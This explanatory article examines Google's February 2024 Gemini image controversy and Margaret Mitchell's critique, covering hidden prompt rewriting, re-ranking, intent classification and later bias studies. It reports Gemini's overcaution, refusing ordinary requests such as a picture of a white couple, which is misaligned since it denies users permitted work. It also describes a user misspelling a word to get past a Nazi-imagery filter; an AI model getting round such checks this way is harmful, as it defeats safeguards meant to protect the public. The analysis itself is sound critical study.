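# Margaret Mitchell on the Google Gemini image controversy of 2024

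## What happened to Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024?

On February 22, 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Users had posted images that showed historically white groups, such as the American founding fathers and German soldiers of 1943, as people of other races. Others complained that Gemini would not draw white people at all. Google apologized. Some critics blamed the field of AI ethics, the study and practice of identifying whom an AI system may harm or benefit and designing it accordingly. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who founded Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her in 2021, replied that Google had failed to apply AI ethics properly.

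### How a chatbot makes a picture

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text. When a user asks for a picture, the chatbot sends a written description, called a prompt, to a separate image model. Gemini used Imagen 2, built by Google's AI lab DeepMind, as Tom's Guide's *Forget ChatGPT and DALL-E* explained at the launch. The prompt sent to the image model may differ from what the user typed. For example, OpenAI's rival chatbot, ChatGPT, adds missing details to a vague request before sending it to the image model DALL·E 3, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

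An image model uses its training data to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and the model learns which pictures tend to go with which words. Those collections come mainly from the United States and Europe, The Washington Post reported, so a request for just "a teacher" tends to produce the kind of teacher most often shown on American and European web pages. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. Studies found that other generators tended to show lighter-skinned men, according to the Associated Press. When the subject is poverty, however, models can overrepresent non-white people. The Post asked Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source image model, for a person receiving social services and got only non-white people, most of them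 dark-skinned, although 63 percent of food stamp recipients in the US were white.

Cleaning the data does not reliably fix this, and it can introduce a new skew. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of its training set, and because women were overrepresented in those images, the filter made the model less likely to draw women. The company later loosened the filter.

By 2024 companies had good reason to correct for such skews before the public saw them. Axios recalled in *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* that Google Photos had once labeled Black people as gorillas and that image generators had repeatedly depicted chief executives as white men. Google's researchers had warned of "social and cultural exclusion and bias" in their 2022 paper on the first Imagen, and gave such concerns as a reason for not releasing a public demo. The Associated Press, which cited that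 paper, reported that Google later changed course because of the competition ChatGPT had started.

OpenAI set the precedent for Gemini's correction. In July 2022 it announced a change to DALL·E that it applied "at the system level", outside the model. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", the pictures would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement did not explain the technique, but in October 2023 OpenAI disclosed that for DALL·E 3 it had tuned ChatGPT to write more varied descriptions of people into the prompts it sent on. This technique, called prompt rewriting, changes the user's request out of the user's sight before it reaches the image model.

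Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* argued that a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits the user, because a chatbot usually has no information about who is using it or whom that person expects to see. This approach also costs far less than filtering billions of image-caption pairs or training the model further.

OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning or not match what the user wants, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. It measured how closely different set-ups came to the behavior it wanted, on a scale useful only for comparing them. Better instructions to ChatGPT raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, while adding a second language model to check and rewrite the prompt raised it as high as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version to keep the system fast and simple. It added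 that its analysis did not explore "context of use", meaning who is using a system, for what purpose and in what setting. Mitchell later made that phrase central to her criticism of Google.

### From launch to pause

Google launched image generation in its chatbot, then called Bard, on February 1, 2024, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). It renamed the chatbot Gemini later that month. The feature was free and worked in English in most countries. In its launch post, *Bard’s latest updates*, Google described watermarks, limits on violent and sexual content, and filters against pictures of named people. It promised "wide-ranging visuals" in general terms but did not mention the race or sex of the people in the pictures.

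Complaints grew in the week of February 19. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and showed the results for requests such as a picture of a Swedish woman. Other users posted pictures of historical figures. The account @EndofWokeness shared what appeared to be Gemini's response to a request for a portrait of an American founding father: a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same post showed a Black woman and a non-white man as Vikings, and an Indian woman and a Black man as popes.

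An X user who posts as John L. generated the pictures of German soldiers. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) reported that he asked for a "1943 German Solidier", misspelling the last word on purpose to get past a filter that otherwise blocked Nazi imagery. The results appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform. John L. supported diverse pictures but thought Google had handled them without nuance.

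Users also complained about refusals. When they asked for a "glamour shot" of a couple and varied only the ethnicity, Gemini produced pictures of Chinese, Jewish and South African couples. It refused to produce one of a white couple, citing the risk of "perpetuating harmful stereotypes and biases". Refusing a request that specified whom to draw is a different fault from the one in the soldier pictures, where Gemini added variety to a request that left no room for it.

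Elon Musk, who owns X and has his own AI company, amplified the posts, as did the psychologist Jordan Peterson. On Wednesday, February 21, Google conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark" on some historical pictures, but said that showing a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world use it. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a post by Jack Krawczyk, who led the product. He said Google would keep showing variety for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but historical prompts had "more nuance to them", and the company would tune the system further to allow for that. By Thursday morning, one of the images was on the front page of the New York Post. Google switched off pictures of people altogether that morning, before it had finished the tuning.

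On Friday, February 23, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine among other businesses, gave a fuller explanation. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, named two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended, treating harmless prompts as sensitive and refusing them. The first cause fits the soldiers and the founding fathers, and the second fits the missing white couples. Raghavan also wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

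Raghavan did not specify whether "tuning" meant further training of the image model or a hidden rewrite of the prompt. He also did not explain why the model had grown more cautious within three weeks. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but would not promise an end to embarrassing or offensive results. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press that he was disappointed by that disclaimer, given how much data and experience Google had.

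Fortune (2024) reported on February 28 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called some of Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable" in a letter to staff that leaked within days. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in a video that Google had "definitely messed up" and blamed mostly a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reported on March 4.

### How solid the record is

Most of what the public saw was screenshots. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the images of the founding fathers and the soldiers, and the Post thought it was unclear how widespread the problem was. Before the shutdown on Thursday, a Post reporter had asked Gemini for pictures of a teacher, an engineer, an influencer, a gay couple, a handsome man and a beautiful woman. All six requests produced white people. Six prompts are a small sample, but they rule out the strongest version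 of the complaint, that Gemini could not or would not show white people at all.

The best independent check on the historical pictures is the one by Adi Robertson, an editor at the technology site The Verge. On February 21, Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, got mixed results:

| Request | Result in The Verge's tests |
|---|---|
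| The Founding Fathers | Group pictures of almost exclusively white men |
| A US senator from the 1800s | People of color, including what appeared to be Black and Native American women |
| A German soldier from 1943 | Refusal on a desktop computer; on a colleague's phone, what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman |
| An American woman | A set that included two white-looking women |
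| Vikings | Refusal for one reporter, pictures for another |

The Verge reproduced the inaccurate pictures of soldiers and found a new error in pictures of senators, which showed women serving before 1922, when the first woman served in the Senate. Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers, the most famous case, were nearly accurate in The Verge's tests. Chance may account for some of the difference, since the same prompt can give different pictures each time. Google may also have been changing the system while reporters were testing it, which would explain some of the refusals. The screenshots don't show how often Gemini went wrong, but The Verge's tests and Google's own admission are firmer evidence that it did, in roughly the way users described.

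Some of the images were more clearly wrong than others. Historical records show who nineteenth-century senators and Wehrmacht soldiers were. A request for "a pope" is harder to judge because it names no period, so the user might want a likeness of past popes or might be imagining the next one. The Catholic Church bars women from the office, but the Post pointed out that several of the cardinals then considered contenders for it were Black men from African countries. It also noted archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

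### Margaret Mitchell and her three statements

Before the controversy, Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team for three years with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2020 the two worked with others on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper published in 2021 about large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. According to Time's introduction to an interview with Mitchell, they argued that such models entrenched social inequalities, partly because companies put size ahead of safety. A Google manager insisted that the company's researchers take their names off the paper or retract it, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025). The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru wanted to discuss the decision, and warned that she would eventually leave if Google did not explain it and address her concerns. Google told her that it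 accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Google fired Mitchell too, on February 19, 2021, five weeks after locking her out of its network. She had publicly blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's departure and used automated software to search her company email for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google said she had violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, in a statement that Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) printed in full. Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quoted a post from that day in which Mitchell wrote that she and her team were "being increasingly punished" for the trauma of Gebru's firing. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had already voiced concern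 about retaliation when Google suspended her access, according to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*.

Both sides agree that the email search took place, but they disagree about whether it was the reason for the firing or the pretext, and no public evidence settles the question. Mitchell came to the Gemini affair with inside knowledge of how Google had treated its ethics researchers, and with a grievance against the company. She had been gone from Google for three years when Gemini's image feature launched, so what she said about how it was built was an expert's inference from the outside. By then she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open-source AI.

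Mitchell made three public statements about Gemini. The first, in the Post on February 22, 2024, the day of the pause, was a technical account of what Google might have done to produce such pictures. The second was a thread on X. The third and longest was an essay in Time answering those who blamed AI ethics. She wrote it between February 23 and 29, because she said Google had released Gemini "earlier this month" and quoted the words "missed the mark", which Raghavan had used in his post of February 23.

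## What did Mitchell say had gone wrong?

Mitchell suggested to The Washington Post two ways Google might have produced such pictures. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. In her essay in Time, she discussed the decisions behind the pictures and who at Google had the power to make those decisions.

### Two ways to produce such pictures

Mitchell said one possible cause was that Google was adding words for ethnicity to users' prompts "under-the-hood", so that "portrait of a chef" reached the image model as "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". She said the system might choose these words at random and might add several to one prompt.

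To illustrate such a rule with invented numbers, suppose the system draws one of five ethnic terms at random for each of four pictures, "white" is one of the five, and the image model always follows the term. Each picture then has a 0.8 chance of showing someone who is not white, so the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Each of the other four groups is equally likely to be missing. That is tolerable for a request such as "a teacher", where no group has to appear. But a typical group of four German soldiers in 1943 would all be white men, and the chance of getting even four white people is 0.2⁴, or one in 625. If the system also adds "man" or "woman" at random, the chance of four white men is one in 10,000.

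The other possibility was re-ranking, which means generating more pictures than the user will see and choosing which to display. In Mitchell's example, Gemini makes ten pictures for each prompt, analyzes the skin tone of the people in them, ranks pictures of people with darker skin higher and shows the top four. The table compares this with picking four of the ten at random. These numbers are also only illustrative.

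| Pictures of darker-skinned people among the ten | Average number shown if four are picked at random | Number shown after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4 |

If three of the ten pictures show darker-skinned people, those three are among the four the user sees. If four do, the user sees no light-skinned people, even though they appear in most of the pictures the model generated.

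Re-ranking can only select from pictures the image model has already made. If all ten pictures show white soldiers, the four that the user sees will too. Prompt rewriting makes the model draw people it would otherwise have left out, so it is the more likely source of the non-white soldiers. It also better explains the founding father in a Native American headdress, since adding a word such as "Indigenous" to the prompt could produce the headdress, while a preference for darker skin would not. Neither mechanism accounts for Gemini's refusals, which Raghavan had blamed on excessive caution. Mitchell did not explain them in her remarks to the Post or in her essay.

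Re-ranking was still a reasonable guess, because Google had already planned something similar for its search engine. In 2022 Google released a ten-shade skin tone scale, developed with the sociologist Ellis Monk, and said it would use the scale to "better detect and rank images" so that searches returned a broader range of people. Google therefore had the idea and some of the tools, but its plan was for existing pictures on the web and doesn't show that Gemini used them.

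Mitchell had worked on the general problem while at Google. In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) asked how a system should choose a few results from a larger pool, such as stock photos for someone who searches for "scientist". They scored the diversity of a set by how closely it matched a target. For each attribute, such as a gender or skin tone, the designer sets a lower and an upper bound on its presence in the set. They did not prescribe the bounds, and wrote that experts in the subject and a broad set of users should consider what suits each task. They assumed that everything in the pool was relevant to the request and, in a footnote, that the request closely captures what the user wants.

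In those terms, Gemini produced its soldiers by applying the same lower bound to every request. A bound that suits "scientist" forces errors in images of a "German soldier from 1943". The 2020 paper allowed for different bounds but left open how a system would tell which kind of request it had received. In 2024 Mitchell faulted Google for not dealing with that problem.

### One correction for every request

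Prompt rewriting and re-ranking both correct for bias after a model has been trained. Mitchell told the Post that companies should focus on the training data instead. In an essay published in Time on February 29, she also criticized Google for taking a "one size fits all" approach, a criticism that would apply to either mechanism.

Mitchell wrote that before building a model, developers should consider its foreseeable uses, including misuse, and ask how to make it as beneficial as possible in those contexts. Then they should work through the errors it is likely to make and address those that disproportionately affect groups subject to discrimination. She thought Google had done much of this work on errors without working out how people would use the model and how it could benefit them.

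Google's developers seemed to have foreseen that the model would show too many white people "in neutral or positive situations", which would amplify a view of the world centered on white people. So Gemini "likely" had a component designed to show users darker skin tones. Mitchell approved of the aim but complained that Google had treated all uses the same. A correction that improves a picture of someone walking a dog spoils a historic depiction, her term for a picture that shows people as they were. Gemini therefore produced a mixture of "refreshingly diverse and cringeworthy outputs".

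Mitchell agreed with critics who called Gemini "too woke" that its images of soldiers were a failure, but she denied that they discredited the effort to show a wider range of people. Removing the correction would have fixed those images but brought back the skew toward white people it was meant to offset. In her view, Google needed to work out what the user was asking for before deciding whether to apply the correction.

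Raghavan gave a similar explanation, that Google's tuning for variety had missed some cases. Mitchell's essay repeated some of his wording, so the two accounts are not independent, but Google and Mitchell, whom it had fired, agreed on the basic error. Raghavan presented it as an oversight, while Mitchell wanted to explain why Google had overlooked those cases and not others.

She overstated the point when she wrote that things go wrong if organizations treat all uses as one or fail to model them at all. She gave the recent spread of AI-generated pornography of Taylor Swift as another result of "this same failure". But Google had anticipated that kind of abuse and limited sexual content and pictures of named people. Gemini failed on a legitimate request for a picture of the past. Google had considered some uses and missed others. That charge is narrower than failing to consider use at all,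 and it fits the rest of her argument better.

### Why Google saw one risk and missed the other

Mitchell thought the difference might be partly due to how easy each embarrassment was to predict. She wrote that a bias toward white people was "an easily foreseeable PR nightmare" because it echoed Google's "Gorilla Incident".

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos, which labels users' pictures automatically, had tagged him and a friend as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled". Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, called the error "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Two former employees later said that the training data had included too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before releasing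 it, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023).

Google responded by stopping the app from labeling anything as a gorilla. When the Times tested the app on 44 images eight years later, it still could not find gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, though it could find cats and kangaroos. In internal tests, Google's Nest security camera had also mistaken some Black people for animals, and the company rushed to fix the problem before release, according to a person who worked there at the time.

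This history supports Mitchell's view that the incident left Google alert to one kind of racial error, though it cannot show what Gemini's developers had in mind. Raghavan's statement in his post that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid "traps we've seen in the past" also fits her view. A company that works from past scandals can easily miss a failure that has not yet caused one. Mitchell made the general point in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that September, describing a technology industry that runs on "rapid hindsight" (Mitchell, 2024, *Oversight of AI*).

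Mitchell had supported a blunt fix before. She joined Google after the gorilla incident, worked with the Photos team, and told the Times that she had favored removing the label "at least for a while". She reasoned that few people need software to label a gorilla, while a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. Google's services have billions of users, so even a one-in-a-billion glitch will reach somebody. Weighing use against harm leads to a different conclusion for Gemini, because pictures of historical people are an obvious request for an image generator.

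### What she said about testing

The simpler complaint, that Google had tested Gemini too little, came mainly from people other than Mitchell. Google's leaders responded with promises about testing. Raghavan said it would be extensive. NPR (2024) reported that Pichai promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". Evals are structured tests of a model's behavior, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

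Mitchell wrote in Time that Gemini's developers "seem to have gotten" the work on likely errors and their effects on different groups "largely right". She found the analysis of foreseeable uses missing, but did not say that Google had run too few tests.

Mitchell's praise was a little imprecise. She had described this work as going through likely errors "in different contexts", but her only evidence that Google had done it was the company's attention to race. She was clearer in her Senate testimony, where she wrote that evaluators should break down a system's results by group and by context of use to judge whether it is fair.

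Another invented example shows why the second breakdown matters. Suppose Google tries 100 prompts, 95 open-ended and five historical. Gemini handles all 95 open-ended prompts well and gets all five historical ones wrong. Its overall score is 95 percent, and a count by ethnic group might look excellent, since every group appears often. Only a breakdown by context shows that it failed every historical request. If the test set has no historical prompts, even ten times as many open-ended prompts will not reveal the fault.

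The right measure can also change with the context. Mitchell's example was cancer detection. If the goal is to reduce the harm that errors do to women, the share of real cancers the system catches may matter more than the share of its alarms that are correct. Likewise, a wide range of faces is correct when the prompt is "a teacher" but not when it is "a German soldier from 1943".

The two complaints overlap in practice. A few testers trying historical prompts would probably have found the problem, as users did within three weeks. But a company needs people who think to try those prompts and people who can delay a launch over the results.

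### Who had the power to object

Mitchell's last explanation was a guess that the people best able to foresee Gemini's uses "were not empowered". She wrote in Time that some people are better than others at anticipating how a technology will be used, and that specialists in human-computer interaction, social science and cognitive science are particularly good at it. Companies, she said, tend to give these specialists less power than engineers.

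In her Senate testimony, Mitchell said that at Google, where she started in 2016, promotions and raises rewarded workers for launching as much as possible. They gained little from foresight, because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". A specialist who persuades a team to hold back a feature, for example, has no launch to show for it.

Mitchell tried to work within this system by turning good practice into something her team could launch. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, documents that describe a model's intended uses and compare its performance across groups such as races, genders and ages. She later wanted Gemini's developers to analyze both. Google's own researchers had been promoting the part of this analysis that was missing from Gemini's development for years before Gemini.

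All this is first-hand evidence about Google up to early 2021. It makes her guess about Gemini plausible, but she did not identify anyone on the project who had raised the problem and been overruled. The right specialists may have been present and missed it, or agreed to launch anyway. Her history with Google also gave her a reason to see her own experience repeated. She wrote in the essay that the company had fired her and Gebru after they warned in a paper about "exactly these kinds of issues" in language models. That overstates the similarity, since they had warned that such models would entrench inequality, and Gemini's soldiers came from an attempt to counter that kind of bias. She drew a sounder connection in her testimony, where she said the idea behind the paper was that developers should research how a system is likely to behave before they build it.

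## What would Mitchell have had Google build instead?

Mitchell would have had Google's developers fill in a chart of who might use Gemini's image feature, and for what, before building it. They would then have built a component to work out what each user wanted before anything altered the request. She published the chart in her Time essay and gave the fullest account of the component in her thread on X.

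### The foresight chart

Mitchell had made the chart years earlier and filled it in with a few Gemini examples for the essay. It pairs groups of people with kinds of use. The people are the system's users and anyone else it affects, and both groups include people the developers have in mind and people they don't. The uses are intended, unintended or out of scope. Developers are meant to fill in the cells.

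Mitchell colored the top row green because beneficial AI is most likely to be possible there, and the middle row red because harm is most likely there. She expected mixed results elsewhere. The colors are only a rough guide, since she also thought unforeseen beneficial uses might turn up among the red cells.

In her essay, Mitchell treats historical pictures as an appropriate use that Google should have foreseen, and AI-generated pornography of Taylor Swift as the kind of misuse that developers should foresee. Swift does not use the system that produces such pictures, so a team that thinks only about its users could easily forget her. This is a good reason to list the people affected separately from users.

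The chart closely resembles the model cards that Mitchell's team introduced at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page record for each released model. One part lists the intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. Their sample card for a smile-detection model listed finding smiling photos as an intended use and judging people's emotions as out of scope.

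The breakdown by group on the same card showed that the detector was wrong more often when it labeled older men as smiling than when it labeled other groups as smiling. Mitchell and her colleagues also wanted developers to test models on difficult cases they could anticipate, as well as typical ones. If a card for Gemini had listed historical pictures as an intended use, Gemini's developers would have had to report how well the model drew them.

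A model card describes a model that already exists, while the chart is for developers who are still deciding what to build. Both depend on the people filling them in. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creators' honesty, and a blank chart will not prompt anyone to think of German soldiers in 1943. Mitchell offers no evidence in her essay that teams with the chart foresee more than teams without it.

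### From a request to a picture

Mitchell's design centers on an intent classifier, which predicts what kind of picture the user wants. It separates historic depictions from what she called dream world depictions, which show the world as it could be. It also detects whether a request is ambiguous or malicious.

If the request is clear and harmless, the user gets what they asked for. If it is ambiguous, the system produces more than one set of pictures and labels each. The user can then say which set is closer, and the system adjusts, within values that the company has stated openly. Four requests show how this would work:

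| Request | What the classifier should conclude | What the user should get |
|---|---|---|
| "A pope" | Ambiguous | Two labeled sets, one historic and one dream world |
| "A papal court in 1510" | Historic | Churchmen of Renaissance Rome, with no added variety |
| "A pope in an imagined world where anyone can hold the office" | Dream world | Popes of different races and sexes |
| A sexual image of Taylor Swift | Malicious | A refusal |

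Gemini's Black pope and Indian woman pope would have been acceptable answers to the first request if Google had labeled them and shown a historic set beside them. Gemini also refused a user who wanted a white couple. Under this design, it would have shown one, because asking for a person of a particular race is not malicious.

When the classifier recognizes a request as historical, as with the papal court, the system can avoid adding variety, but it still needs information about who was there. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately image models depict such people. It used 756 cases, each a group of people who took part in a historical event. A language model used Wikipedia to label the races or sexes involved, and human checkers found about 93 percent of a sample of the labels correct.

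The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". They could not test Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial groups. One score was the share of those seven groups that a picture correctly included or correctly left out. These are the results for DALL·E 3 with one of the two phrases they tried:

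| Instructions | Average score for race |
|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% |
| Diversity phrase | 56.6% |
| Diversity phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% |
| Diversity phrase and facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% |
| Diversity phrase and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% |

The diversity phrase caused the kind of errors that users had seen in Gemini. But DALL·E 3 was often wrong without it, so a classifier that only switched off the correction would have left many errors in place. Looking up the facts helped a little more, though that gain may be overstated because Wan and colleagues searched Wikipedia in the same way to write the answer key.

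Step-by-step reasoning recovered almost all the lost accuracy on race but was less reliable on sex. In some cases the language model correctly worked out that only men had taken part in an event, then planned how to change that because the instructions called for diversity. This supports Mitchell's view that the system has to decide whether a correction applies.

### Could one better instruction do the job?

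In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt that giving the model one carefully worded instruction about when to vary people would work, though it would be simpler than a classifier, which adds a step to every request. They began with Gemini's images of soldiers and cited Mitchell's essay, but they tested ten language models and no image models.

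They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. On half, the model should distinguish between groups, for example because a law treats them differently, and on the other half it should treat them alike. They used two measures. "Difference awareness" is the share of the first half on which the model drew the correct distinction. "Contextual awareness" is the number of those correct distinctions divided by the sum of that number and the number of needless distinctions the model drew on the second half. A model that draws 800 correct distinctions on 1,000 questions from the first half and 400 needless ones on 1,000 from the second scores 0.8 on difference awareness and 800/1,200, or about 0.67, on contextual awareness.

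Two models that scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on these. Instructions to avoid bias made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered instead that neither sex was. Instructions to notice group differences improved difference awareness but worsened contextual awareness. Wang and colleagues concluded that no single prompt was likely to tell a model when to treat groups differently.

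The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The more capable models in the study already had better contextual awareness, though not better difference awareness. Still, the results match what happened to Gemini, where an instruction that helped with one kind of request harmed another.

Wang and colleagues suggested offering several options when a request doesn't specify whether the answer should show the world as it is or as it should be. Their example was a Turkish sentence that can mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", for which a translation tool can show both. Google Translate started doing this years before Gemini, so Google already had a version of Mitchell's labeled sets in another product.

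### Whose dream world?

Some requests, such as "a lawyer", are so common and open-ended that a company will want a default. Mitchell favored a dream world for unspecified requests about the present. People have different dream worlds, though, and the company has to pick one.

About 5 percent of American lawyers are Black. A hundred pictures of lawyers that matched the profession would include about five Black lawyers, while a hundred split equally among four racial groups would include 25. Matching the US population or the world's would give other numbers. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the lawyer example to ask whether models should show current reality or an "aspirational future", and left the choice to schools, companies and other institutions.

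Their own measurements show how much a model's result depends on the population it is compared with. They asked three image models for pictures of people in 50 occupations, from 50 places and with 50 surnames, and compared 100 pictures for each prompt with US census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census. It showed a much higher share of Asian people than the US population has, which brought it closer to the world population.

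Google would still have to choose a default under Mitchell's design, but labels and stated values would tell users what it was, and they could ask for something else. In February 2024 the default was hidden, and users discovered it from the results. Mitchell's design would be an improvement, though the default would still matter a great deal because many people will take the first picture they are given.

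The two categories also don't cover everything. When Mucher and colleagues asked Google's Imagen 4 Fast for "a person from Baltimore", it showed far too many white people compared with the census. Showing more Black people would have made the pictures more realistic, so it would be odd to label the result a dream world. Mitchell's historic category covers people as they were or as the training data records them, and for Baltimore those differ. The system would need a third category for the present as it is, and the facts to fill it.

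### How often could it be wrong?

For ordinary requests from well-meaning users, a classifier that is right about 99 percent of the time seems easy enough to build. The chatbot's language model contains rough information about who fought for Germany in 1943, and the system could use it before generating an image. Getting to 99.99 percent is much harder, especially when users try to fool the classifier.

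Suppose that two in every 100 requests are historical and the classifier labels 99 percent of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 requests, it labels 198 of the 200 historical ones as historical, along with 98 of the other 9,800. So about a third of the requests it labels as historical aren't.

Most of those mistakes would do little harm. Someone who asked for a teacher would get less varied pictures than the company intended. The two missed historical requests could produce more soldiers like Gemini's, and with enough users somebody would post them, but that is far better than applying the correction to all 200.

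The calculation is different for sexual images of real people, because a malicious user can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance, that falls to about 1 percent. The user who got Gemini to draw German soldiers had evaded a filter by misspelling one word.

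A blunt rule may work better for pictures of named people. A company can block them all, as Google tried to do at Gemini's launch, and accept that users will lose some harmless pictures of celebrities. The rule can fail too, but it does not require the system to guess what the user intends. The Swift example therefore supports Mitchell's call for foresight more than it supports her classifier. Historical pictures are a better case for the classifier, because a blunt rule would either spoil or block them.

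### Would better data have been enough?

In The Washington Post story, which the Anchorage Daily News (2024) reprinted, Mitchell had proposed better training data as the remedy, saying there was no need for "racist systems if we curate data well from the start". But developers can add an intent classifier after training, and in her design it often decides whether to apply the kind of correction she wanted companies to rely on less.

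The two proposals are compatible but solve different problems. Better data could stop a model from drawing nearly every lawyer as white, but it wouldn't show whether someone who types "a pope" wants a likeness of past popes or an imagined one. A collection that accurately recorded every pope would contain only men. Even if developers added pictures of imaginary women popes, the system would still need a way to determine when to draw them.

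Better data would also make the classifier's mistakes less harmful. In the example above, the 98 ordinary requests that the classifier mistook for historical would still produce varied pictures if the underlying model did so without help. In her thread, Mitchell presented better data as the ideal because the system would then not need to alter requests. But curation on that scale is slow and expensive, and it can backfire, as OpenAI's filtering had. For a feature that Google wanted to release in early 2024, a classifier was the more practical fix.

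### What Google did next

Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, at first for paying subscribers, using a newer model called Imagen 3. NPR reported that Pichai's February letter had promised "updated product guidelines" and "structural changes" as well as more testing. Guidelines can specify when to vary the people in a picture, but the system must still be able to recognize those cases.

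Tests of later Google models found the skew toward white people that the company had tried to correct in 2024. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two image models four unspecific prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model. Software classified 95.9 percent of the people in the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as white, none as Black or Asian, and 93.7 percent as women. For OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, it classified 96.9 percent as white and 70.6 percent as men.

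Mucher and colleagues found a similar pattern in Imagen 4 Fast, which showed too many white people in most of their tests. It also showed a smaller share of Black people than the census did for every prompt where the census share was above 5 percent. They planned to generate 15,000 pictures with each model, and their classifier labeled only 172 of Imagen's as showing a Black person.

Both studies used software to judge race from faces, and such judgments are uncertain. Mucher and colleagues' classifier matched two people's judgments fairly well overall but poorly on who looked Hispanic. They also used a fast, cheap version of Imagen. Balestri used Google's developer interface, so the results would not reflect any prompt rewriting in the Gemini chatbot. But the skew is too large for labeling errors to explain most of it.

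These results are what one would expect from Mitchell's account if Google had removed or weakened its correction without fixing the data. They don't establish that Google did so. Neither study included historical prompts, so the results also can't show whether the newer models would draw the soldiers of 1943 correctly.

Google's more advanced models have some of the abilities that Mitchell's design requires. According to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Google's documentation for Nano Banana Pro, an image model released in November 2025, describes "advanced reasoning" and the ability to revise a picture over several turns of conversation. Reasoning could help a model judge what a user wants, and revision lets the user correct the model's mistakes.

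However, the model did badly at recognizing misuse. For *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked it for pictures to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and it produced pictures for all 30.

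## Does the evidence support Mitchell or those who blamed AI ethics?

Accounts of Gemini's inner workings that appeared after the pause mostly support Mitchell's guess that Google was rewriting prompts. The evidence for her other guess, that the right experts lacked power, is weaker and partly contradictory. She also didn't explain the one-sided text answers that some of Google's critics found most revealing.

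### The case against Google's culture

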